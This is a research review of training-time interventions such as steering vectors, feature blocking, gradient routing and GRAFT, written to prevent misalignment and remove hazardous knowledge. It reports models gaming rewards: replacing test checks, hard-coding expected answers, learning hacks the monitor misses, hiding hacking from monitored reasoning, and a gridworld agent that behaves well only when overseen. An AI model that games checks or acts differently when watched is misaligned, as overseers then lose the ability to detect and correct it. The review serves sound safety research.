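An activation edit that improves some answers can damage others. In *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined questions that a model had answered wrongly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For each question, they computed the difference in activations between the wrong and right answers. These differences varied widely in size and direction, so no single vector could have corrected every answer.

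The MARI method trains several low-rank edits at one layer and token position. Each training example updates only the edit that produces the lowest error on it, which encourages the edits to specialise. When someone uses the model, the correct answer is unknown, so MARI applies the edit that makes the model most confident.

A gate turns the edit on or off for each prompt. MARI makes a small trial edit to the prompt's activations and measures how far it shifts the activations in later layers. If the median shift is below a threshold, the model answers without the edit. The gate in *CLEAR* was instead trained to estimate whether a prompt was harmful.

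The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B in percent, including versions of MARI without the gate and with only one edit.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Social bias | Refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 | 60.8 | 85.1 | 65.9 |
| Representation fine-tuning | 50.6 | 63.7 | 86.1 | 66.0 |
| MARI | 61.8 | 79.2 | 86.6 | 66.6 |
| MARI, no gate | 65.2 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 57.5 |
| MARI, one edit | 45.8 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 66.2 |

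Without the gate, the model lost more than eight points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so it matters a great deal which inputs the method edits. MARI helped much less with refusal than with truthfulness or bias. Across six models it raised the refusal rate by only 1.5 to 3.2 points, and in the largest, Qwen2.5 32B, an ordinary steering vector did slightly better. The TruthfulQA score comes from multiple-choice questions, so it measures whether a model can pick out a true answer, not whether it tells the truth in its own words.

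### Supplying a trait so that the weights don't learn it

The edits described so far stay in place when people use the model. Developers can also apply an edit during fine-tuning, to influence what the weights learn, and remove it afterward.

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this idea with persona vectors, which are directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy or an "evil" character. As *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes, researchers build one by prompting a model to answer questions while showing the trait and then its opposite, and discarding answers that don't fit. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations, as with the misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-14B.

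In preventative steering, developers try to keep a model from becoming evil, for example, by adding the persona vector for evil to its activations while they fine-tune it on data that might teach that trait. A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose fitting the training answers requires an activation of 5 along the persona vector and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 5. If the steering vector supplies 5, no error remains in that direction, so training doesn't change the weights to correct it. If the vector supplies 8, training changes the weights to supply −3, and the model is left at −3 once developers remove the vector.

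Grant and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on evil answers moved the model's activations 5.7 units along the persona vector from their original position. With preventative steering, which adds the vector during training, the same fine-tuning moved them 7.0 units in the opposite direction.

The usual explanation is that the vector accounts for the trait in the data, which leaves less for the weights to learn. If this were the full explanation, adding the vector should lower the training error, but it did so only at low strengths, with the lowest error at 0.75. At a strength of 2, the error was higher than with no vector, yet the protection was better. The stronger settings therefore resemble the overshoot from 5 to 8.

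Grant and colleagues also manipulated the gradient directly, without adding a vector. When they forced its component along the persona vector to point away from the trait, the model's evil score fell from 90.0 to 0.5 out of 100. Deleting that component instead left the score at 89.6, so the model could evidently learn the trait through other directions. Deleting it during preventative steering only weakened the protection, so the reversed gradient explains only part of the steering's effect.

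A written instruction can also supply the trait. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. After training, the model answered in English when the instruction was removed, but still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supplies the trait through removable weights, called an inoculation adapter.

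Preventative steering protects better at higher strengths. After training on the most evil data, the model had an evil score of 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. But stronger steering also makes it harder for the model to learn harmless behavior. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capitals, steering at a strength of 2 lowered the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 and the use of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%.

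The vector has to match the trait. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil behaviour, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. Even a matching vector sometimes has little effect. For hallucination, steering lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and had almost no effect in Qwen3-4B. Preventative steering can also weaken a trait that the model already has. Grant and colleagues made a model evil, then continued training it on evil data. The model ended up 61 points less evil with preventative steering than without it.

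### Deleting or blocking a direction during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. It deletes chosen concept directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so that training can't use them to reduce the error.

Training may counteract the deletion by representing the concept elsewhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses this process in a two-layer linear model. Suppose a model outputs p + q, where the hidden value p carries an unwanted concept and the hidden value q carries a useful one. If developers set p to zero, training can restore the missing part of the output by writing the unwanted concept into q.

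*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) is less drastic, letting the model keep its original activity along the chosen directions and penalising only growth beyond it. To choose the directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice until it showed emergent misalignment, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that had changed most. They steered along each candidate to find ones that could make the original model misaligned when pushed one way and repair the misaligned model when pushed the other way. They selected twenty features, all at layer 20.

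They then fine-tuned the original model again. For a feature that rises with misalignment, with activity z in the model being trained and z₀ in a frozen copy of the original, the added penalty is:

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

If z₀ is 2 and training raises z to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If z falls to 1, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

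The model was meant to learn the bad financial advice without becoming misaligned in general. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 40% of the general test prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of the incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

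The same twenty features also worked for other kinds of training data. Across six domains, including medical advice and insecure code, one setting cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

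They also ran a kind of control that several of the projection defences lack, penalising either random features or features chosen only because they had changed a lot. This reduced misalignment only partly or not at all, so the benefit depended on which features were penalised and didn't come simply from restricting training.

When training continued beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties and with the later layers frozen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on a model that had become misaligned again and found new features at layer 20 that could also control the behaviour. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower during longer training. The original twenty features were therefore enough to produce misalignment, but the model could also learn it through others.

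## How does gradient routing control where a network learns?

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked twenty features during fine-tuning, misalignment eventually returned through other features. Gradient routing instead gives a behaviour one place to develop, which can later be removed. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 with several small demonstrations. Their language-model results, and those of two later methods, Selective Gradient Masking and REX, concern knowledge of subjects such as Spanish and biology, not values.

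### Changing only the backward pass

In the forward pass of each training step, the network turns an example into a prediction. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the error, layer by layer, to find the gradient for each weight. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient on each connection by a number that the developer chooses for that example. If every number is 1, this is ordinary training. A 0 stops the gradient at that connection. Cloud and colleagues mostly used zeros and ones, and applied them to a few layers.

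The method takes one extra line of code per layer:

x = mask \* act + (1 − mask) \* detach(act)

Here act is the layer's activations, and mask is 1 where the gradient may pass and 0 elsewhere. The detach function returns the same activations but makes the training program treat them as constants. If an activation is 7, a mask of 1 gives 7 + 0 and a mask of 0 gives 0 + 7. The next layer receives 7 either way, but the gradient flows back only when the mask is 1.

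Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at 1, the target is 0, the loss is the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. The output is 2, so the gradient for each weight is 2 × 2 = 4. One step of ordinary training would subtract 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 from each weight, leaving both at 0.6. If the developer routes the example to w₂, w₂ still moves to 0.6 but w₁ stays at 1.

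After more training steps on the same example, w₂ falls to −1 and the output reaches 0. The network has then learned the task by changing only w₂. But w₂ had to move twice as far as in ordinary training, where both weights would have ended at 0. The weights in a reserved region have to change more because the learning isn't spread across the whole network.

Training a LoRA adapter on a frozen model is a special case of the same idea, in which all the training data updates one region of the parameters. Gradient routing lets the choice of region depend on the data.

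### The first demonstrations

Cloud and colleagues began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Theirs compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty on large values to encourage the halves to specialise. They then trained a new decoder on each half. The decoder for the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Digits don't normally separate like this. Even an autoencoder trained on only five of the digits produces codes with enough information to reconstruct the other five.

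Cloud and colleagues next trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Its layers pass information to one another through a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In layers 6 to 18, the researchers blocked the gradient through every number except the first wherever the next token was "California". Although they had routed only "California", the tokens most closely aligned with the first number after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Increasing that number made the model write about California. Developers normally have to estimate a steering vector after training, but the researchers had chosen this one's direction beforehand.

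To remove knowledge, they used a procedure called expand-route-ablate:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch, and on chosen tokens lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that mainly the new neurons learn from them.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune the model very briefly on other data to repair the damage.

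Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. One fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. These were the "forget" data, which held the knowledge they wanted to remove, and the rest were the "retain" data. They compared the method with data filtering, which trains a new model without the forget data. When some of the forest stories had no label, expand-route-ablate removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when they routed more data. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

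A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, is less convincing. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The increase was almost as large (0.17) on virology tokens that they had not routed, so the effect went beyond the 20 chosen tokens. However, two documents provide much less retraining than 32 steps of varied web text, which probably explains some of the gap between virology and web text.

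Only one of the demonstrations concerned what a system pursues rather than what it knows. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, and the episode ended when it reached either a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. They could observe which one it had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were. An agent trained with ordinary rewards exploited this by avoiding the ghost when it was under oversight and going to nearby ghosts when it wasn't.

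The routed agent had two expert modules, one for each kind of square. Whenever the researchers could see where an episode had ended, they updated only the matching expert and trained a gate to select it. In other episodes, they updated the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond expert. This agent performed better than the alternatives even when the researchers could oversee only 1% of squares, and at 5% it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. The experiment shows that routing can separate two goals, although each goal was only to reach one kind of square.

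### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce the damage to other abilities. Their variant, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves some neurons and attention heads (separate units within the attention part) in every layer. It then treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
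| Labelled forget data | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled retain data | Reserved part switched off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled data | Whole network | All |

Switching off the reserved part for labelled retain data trains the rest of the network to work without it, so deleting that part later disrupts the network less. Developers can leave any text they are unsure about unlabelled.

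The other change is where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, whereas Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the weights. Suppose a forget example with an input of 1 passes through a weight u to produce an activation, which then passes through a weight v to produce the output. Both weights are 1 and lie outside the reserved part, the target is 0, and the loss and step size are the same as before. Masking the activation's gradient keeps u at 1, but v comes after the activation, so it still falls from 1 to 0.8, even though forget data should not change it. The mask also stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers by this path, so reserved weights in those layers are updated with an incomplete gradient.

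Selective Gradient Masking instead computes every gradient normally, then discards those for u and v before the update. Both weights stay at 1, and earlier layers receive the full gradient. The difference was large in an experiment with Wikipedia articles, where the original masking left a model about as well trained as a filtered model that had completed only 20% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish afterward. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. When they left 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, deleting the reserved part removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as perfect filtering would have. The model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

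They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles, so articles about medicine or the environment still contained plenty of biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each model's final loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of its full training compute, so the penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

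| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 6% |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because more general text took the place of the removed articles. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. (An appendix gives its penalty for general knowledge as 5% instead of 6%.) However, the weak filter removed nearly as much biology with far lower penalties. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may look practical here, but argue that the largest models could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

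Deleting the reserved part also made biology slow to relearn. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it knew as much biology as a model trained on everything. This took 92 million biology tokens after either Selective Gradient Masking or strict filtering, and 85 million after weak filtering. It took only 13 million after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a trained model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. RMU had evidently hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

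A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models, stopping their training early so that their general knowledge was similar to that of the Selective Gradient Masking model. In this comparison, Selective Gradient Masking did about as well as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed.

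Strong isolation also kept the model from learning biology well in the first place. Even with the reserved part still attached, the model had an 85% compute penalty on the subject. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer masked weights, reduced this penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved part then raised it to 88%. A developer who wants both a knowledgeable model and a safe one from the same training run has to accept less complete removal.

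### How much leaks out

Unlabelled forget data can change any weight, so some of what the model learns from it should end up outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues measure this leakage by comparing the model with ordinary ones trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, they trained the 64-million-parameter model on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

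Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. It also fell steadily as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved part took up a smaller share of the larger networks. This trend is encouraging, but today's largest models are more than ten thousand times bigger than the largest one tested. Spanish is also an easy case because it has its own vocabulary.

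### Absorption

Low leakage is surprising, since nothing forces what the network learns from unlabelled data into the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to absorption. In their account, routing a limited set of data creates features in the reserved part that are useful for a broader task. Those features also help predict related data that the developer hasn't routed. This reduces the error on that data, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

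Suppose labelled examples have already moved w₂ in the two-weight network to −0.5 while w₁ remains at 1, so the output is 0.5. An unlabelled example of the same task then lowers each weight by only 0.1, compared with 0.4 at the start. If w₂ had already reached −1, the example would change neither weight.

The reserved part can also receive a larger share of each update. If the reserved neuron were three times as active on this kind of example, the output would be w₁ + 3w₂, and w₂ would receive three times the gradient that w₁ did. Ward and colleagues, who apply gradient routing to reward hacking, treat this as a separate mechanism from the first. They call the first "inoculation" and use "absorption" only for the second. Cloud and colleagues use "absorption" more broadly, and their description of it fits inoculation better, so much of the evidence for absorption in their sense doesn't show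 that the reserved part receives a larger share.

The clearest evidence for the broader effect is a comparison with DEMix, an older design in which forest stories pass through one expert module and all other stories through another. With complete labels, deleting the forest expert removed knowledge of forests. When any labels were missing, deleting it made the model better at forest stories, because the general expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and from far more text overall. DEMix uses only one expert per layer at a time, so the forest expert could not reduce the error on unlabelled stories. The contrast with expand-route-ablate is what we would expect from Cloud and colleagues' explanation. Roland and colleagues also found that their separate modules isolated knowledge better than filtering or LoRA did when half the data had no labels.

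Shilov and colleagues looked for the second mechanism directly. In a model trained with perfect labels, they turned off all masking and measured how strongly new stories would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights, and English stories mostly changed the unreserved weights. This shows where updates go once the reserved part has specialised, but not how a model behaves while it is still learning from incomplete labels. The unreserved weights also received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems inconsistent with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size.

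There is less evidence that absorption works for behaviour. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it "weak", and in their exploratory tests, gradients separated less strongly than Shilov and colleagues had found. Ward and colleagues also describe an explanation specific to reinforcement learning. A model that already earns its reward through hacks the monitor detects gains less from undetected ones, so it may rarely try them, which would leave the reserved part little to absorb.

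Absorption also probably depends on the kind of labelling error. In most of these experiments the missing labels were random, so the labelled examples resembled the unlabelled ones. Wikipedia was a harder test because the unlabelled biology was in different kinds of articles. Selective Gradient Masking still removed more of it than filtering did. Inconsistent labels may do more harm than missing ones. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a related method that assigns each repeated text its own set of neurons, to keep memorised passages separate from general learning. The method isolated the passages less well when half of the labels linking a text to its neurons were inconsistent.

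Values could be harder to absorb than any of these subjects. A single word is often enough to identify a text as Spanish, and biology has many terms of its own, so a reserved neuron can easily respond to examples it wasn't trained on. But flattery uses much the same words as ordinary politeness, so a reserved part trained on obvious flattery might not respond to subtle flattery, and the rest of the network would then learn the subtle kind.

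### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

All of these language models learned from scratch with the reserved part already in place. Gradient routing can control where new learning goes, but it can't move what a finished model has already learned. Suppose ordinary training has already brought w₁ and w₂ to 0, so that the output matches the target. Routing more examples to w₂ changes nothing, because there is no error left to correct. Deleting w₂ changes nothing either, because w₁ and w₂ already share the solution.

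*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) was an early attempt to move learning after training. It redirects the effects of corrupted training data, including samples that nobody has identified, into newly added parameters and then drops them. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, apply a similar idea to hazardous knowledge in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many expert modules. Their method, REX, has four steps:

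1. Add eight experts to each layer by copying the ones that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones and cannot use the new ones.
3. During this training, penalise the router, which chooses the experts, when it sends too little hazardous text or too much general text to the new experts.
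4. Delete the new experts and apply RMU to the remaining ones.

The second step relies partly on forgetting. The old experts train only on general text, which doesn't reinforce their hazardous knowledge, so that knowledge should fade.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where random guessing scores 25%. The last three rows of the table show scores after further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions.

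| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 35B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, new experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Full REX | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Full REX, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Full REX, fine-tuned with new experts attached | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

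Deleting the new experts left most of the hazardous knowledge in place. In Intern-S2, the score was 68.4% with the gradient masks alone, without the router penalties or the ban on general text using the new experts. This is the clearest sign that masking works less well on a finished model. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts hardly changed the score, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge. But the low scores before fine-tuning come more from RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, than from moving the knowledge.

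Moving the knowledge matters more once training resumes. RMU alone then lost nearly all of its effect, while full REX kept part of it. Full REX also lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, although much of the loss was in biology and health.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where Qwen's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. They reattached the hazardous experts before fine-tuning so that those experts would take up any related learning, then deleted them again. Only the developer can do this, because people who download the public model don't have the deleted experts. Their fine-tuning would be closer to the row above, where Qwen's score rose to 63.0%. Jin and colleagues also left the life-science portion out of the instruction data, so someone deliberately retraining the model on biology could probably raise the score further.

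## Can unwanted behaviour be trained into a part that is then removed?

Gradient routing can isolate a subject such as Spanish, but that doesn't show it can isolate a behaviour. The most thorough test on behaviour so far concerns reward hacking. To prevent hacking, developers can use a monitor, a program or model that flags unwanted behaviour during training, and lower the reward for every attempt it flags. But monitors miss some hacks, and these remain as rewarding as before, so the model may learn to hack only in ways the monitor misses. The monitor then flags nothing, and the developers may conclude that the hacking has stopped.

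### Google's training accident

Something similar happened at Google in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

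If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made it mention hacking less. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, because it covers only what the model mentioned. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

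### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues use the monitor differently. In their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), a flag changes which parameters learn from an attempt but not the reward the attempt earns:

1. Freeze the original model and add two equal groups of new neurons to the MLP in every layer. One group is the retain adapter, for wanted behaviour, and the other is the forget adapter, for unwanted behaviour.
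2. With both adapters attached, let the model attempt each task several times, and score the attempts as usual.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, update both adapters. If it does, update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. In the same training steps, switch off the forget adapter and train the retain adapter on similar tasks that offer no way to hack. This is anchor training.
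5. When training ends, delete the forget adapter.

Doubling the forget adapter's learning on flagged attempts keeps the monitor from acting as a penalty. An unflagged attempt gives one unit of learning to each adapter, or two in total, and a flagged attempt gives two units to the forget adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and training would again favour the undetected ones. Anchor training is included because the model would otherwise never train with only the retain adapter attached, which is the form people will use.

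Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well than groups of neurons did. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add up to a single update, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. If each product could be any matrix, both would get the same gradient from every unflagged attempt and learn the same thing. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this problem at low rank. Two groups of neurons are less alike, because each computes its own intermediate values. In Qwen3-8B, each group had 64 neurons per layer, and the two together added about 0.7% to the model's parameters.

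One of their small tasks asks simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point. On questions about colour, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1, up to 0.3. Adding these words is the hack. The monitor flags all of them except "indeed". The table also shows what would happen under a penalty of 10, the size Ward and colleagues used for this task.

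| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | Reward with penalty | Adapters that GRAFT updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 | Forget only |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | Both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 | Forget only |

With the penalty, the answer with "indeed" gets the highest reward, and the model learned to use that word consistently. Under GRAFT, answers with "actually" and "indeed" get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the word that the monitor misses.

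GRAFT could also fail in the third row, because that answer updates the retain adapter as well. GRAFT reinforces attempts that score above the average of the unflagged attempts at the same question. If the model had given only these four answers, the average would be 1.05, and the update would push both adapters towards "indeed" and away from the plain answer. The routing rule alone does not keep undetected hacks out of the part that stays.

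### An arithmetic game with a faulty check

The largest reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B and a number game called Countdown. The model has to combine a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 98 from 44, 19 and 35 by adding them. It returns both its solution and the program that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes.

This setup allows three main hacks. The model can replace the check with one that accepts anything, delete the rule that it must use each number once, or swap in an easier problem. The monitor flagged only the first. An initial round of fine-tuning had left the model hacking on 4.7% of attempts, so that it would find the hacks more consistently during reinforcement learning.

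With no countermeasure, the model learned to replace the check on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a penalty, it never replaced the check but deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made no real difference. A developer who could detect only replaced checks would have thought the model trained with the penalty did not hack.

The model trained with GRAFT replaced the check on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were attached. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6%, below the rate before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game that offered no way to cheat, which they used to measure skill, the solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before training (an appendix gives 60.2% before and 79.2% after, a gain of 19 points). A model trained with GRAFT but without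 routing matched this gain but still hacked far more often, so the drop in hacking came from the routing.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to misbehave during training, and preventative steering both reduced hacking less than GRAFT and ended with lower solve rates. When Ward and colleagues made hacking impossible on half of the prompts, all the methods reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting reduced hacking as much as GRAFT did. The model could keep learning the game from the prompts that required an honest solution, even if it hacked on all the others.

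The forget adapter's effect extended beyond the hack it had learned in Countdown. Ward and colleagues gave the model programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, in the same format as Countdown. With both adapters attached, the model hacked on 39.6% of them, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning. Most often it wrote the expected answers into its code, a hack it could not have learned from Countdown. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%.

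But this depended heavily on the prompt format. Ward and colleagues tried five versions of the prompts that looked less like Countdown. In four of them, the model with both adapters hacked at nearly the same rate as the original model, so deleting the forget adapter removed almost no hacking, and it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

### Six small tasks

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, on six simple tasks. The task most closely related to values rewards flattery. The model answers questions about household objects and earns extra reward for using words such as "wonderful", "lovely" and "beautiful", but the monitor detects only "beautiful".

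When flagged attempts were penalised or left out of training, almost all of the resulting models' hacks were kinds the monitor missed. GRAFT models hacked less after deletion than models trained with any other method, and they still improved on the intended tasks. Before deletion, they used detected and undetected hacks alike, so they had not learned which hacks the monitor missed.

These results come from routing combined with a reward penalty. Ward and colleagues found it hard to design separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same tasks with the forget adapter switched off and subtracted 2 from the reward of any flagged attempt. About a fifth of the attempts were run this way, so the retain adapter was exposed to a penalty on far fewer attempts than in the comparison runs.

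GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the hacks it could recognise. It was less reliable when the monitor could not recognise the most common hack. In an addition task with the same four extra words, the monitor originally caught "indeed", which appeared in about four fifths of the model's early hacks. When Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks the monitor caught with those it missed, so that it missed "indeed", the final model hacked at a rate of about 60%.

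Ward and colleagues explain that GRAFT still worked on other tasks after the same swap because the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the hacks. But the share it could detect at the start of training can't be the whole explanation. GRAFT worked on the banana task even though the monitor could detect only about a fifth of the early hacks, roughly the same share as in the swapped addition task. It may matter more which hacks the model comes to rely on as training continues. Ward and colleagues had tuned the original tasks so that ordinary training led to a high rate of detectable hacks.

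### Learning from records that contain hacks

Ward and colleagues trained the largest model, Qwen3-32B, by imitation rather than reinforcement. They fine-tuned it on records of stronger models doing programming tasks, and half of these records contained reward hacking. They labelled a random fifth of the hacking records and routed those to the forget adapter. The other records updated both adapters, except for a random 1% used for anchor training. About 44% of the unlabelled records still contained hacks.

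They then gave the model 99 new tasks and prompted it to look for ways to cheat the grading. The GRAFT model cheated on none of them. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on roughly 30%, and the GRAFT model without routing cheated on roughly 80%. The GRAFT model also solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data.

GRAFT surprisingly did better than perfect filtering, which removes every bad example. Filtering can only keep a model from learning new hacks, so it left the original rate at 30%. GRAFT must have done more than isolate what the data taught. It may have overshot, as preventative steering does at high strengths. If the forget adapter pushed the model towards hacking, the honest records would have trained the retain adapter to push the other way, and that push would remain after the forget adapter was deleted. Zero is also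 not obviously the right score. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a model that won't cheat when told to is failing to follow instructions, which would be a fault in a model meant for security testing.

Without the prompt, the results were much less clear. Nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. That includes GRAFT without routing, which solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each result also comes from a single training run.

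### Why undetected hacks might disappear too

Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the retain adapter may learn little from undetected hacks.

The first explanation, which they call preempting exploration, is that a model that already gets reward from detected hacks has little to gain from others. In the banana task, an answer with "actually", "exactly" and "quite" already gets the maximum bonus of 0.3, so adding "indeed" doesn't increase it. This explanation fits the Countdown results, where the undetected hacks never became common, but it can't explain the results for Qwen3-32B, whose training records were fixed in advance, or for those small tasks in which the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout.

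The other two are inoculation, in which undetected hacks cause only small updates, and absorption in the narrow sense, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, GRAFT did better than an adapter trained on the labelled hacks beforehand and then frozen, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's result. This is weak evidence for absorption, because the comparison used one run per method and the direct gradient measurements showed little separation.

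If the protection comes mostly from preempting exploration, it lasts only while the detected hacks still earn reward. A developer who discovered the faulty check in Countdown and repaired it halfway through training might then see the model start deleting the rule about using each number once.

### Where GRAFT falls short

GRAFT often leaves a model worse at the intended task than a penalty would. Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so some useful skill can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

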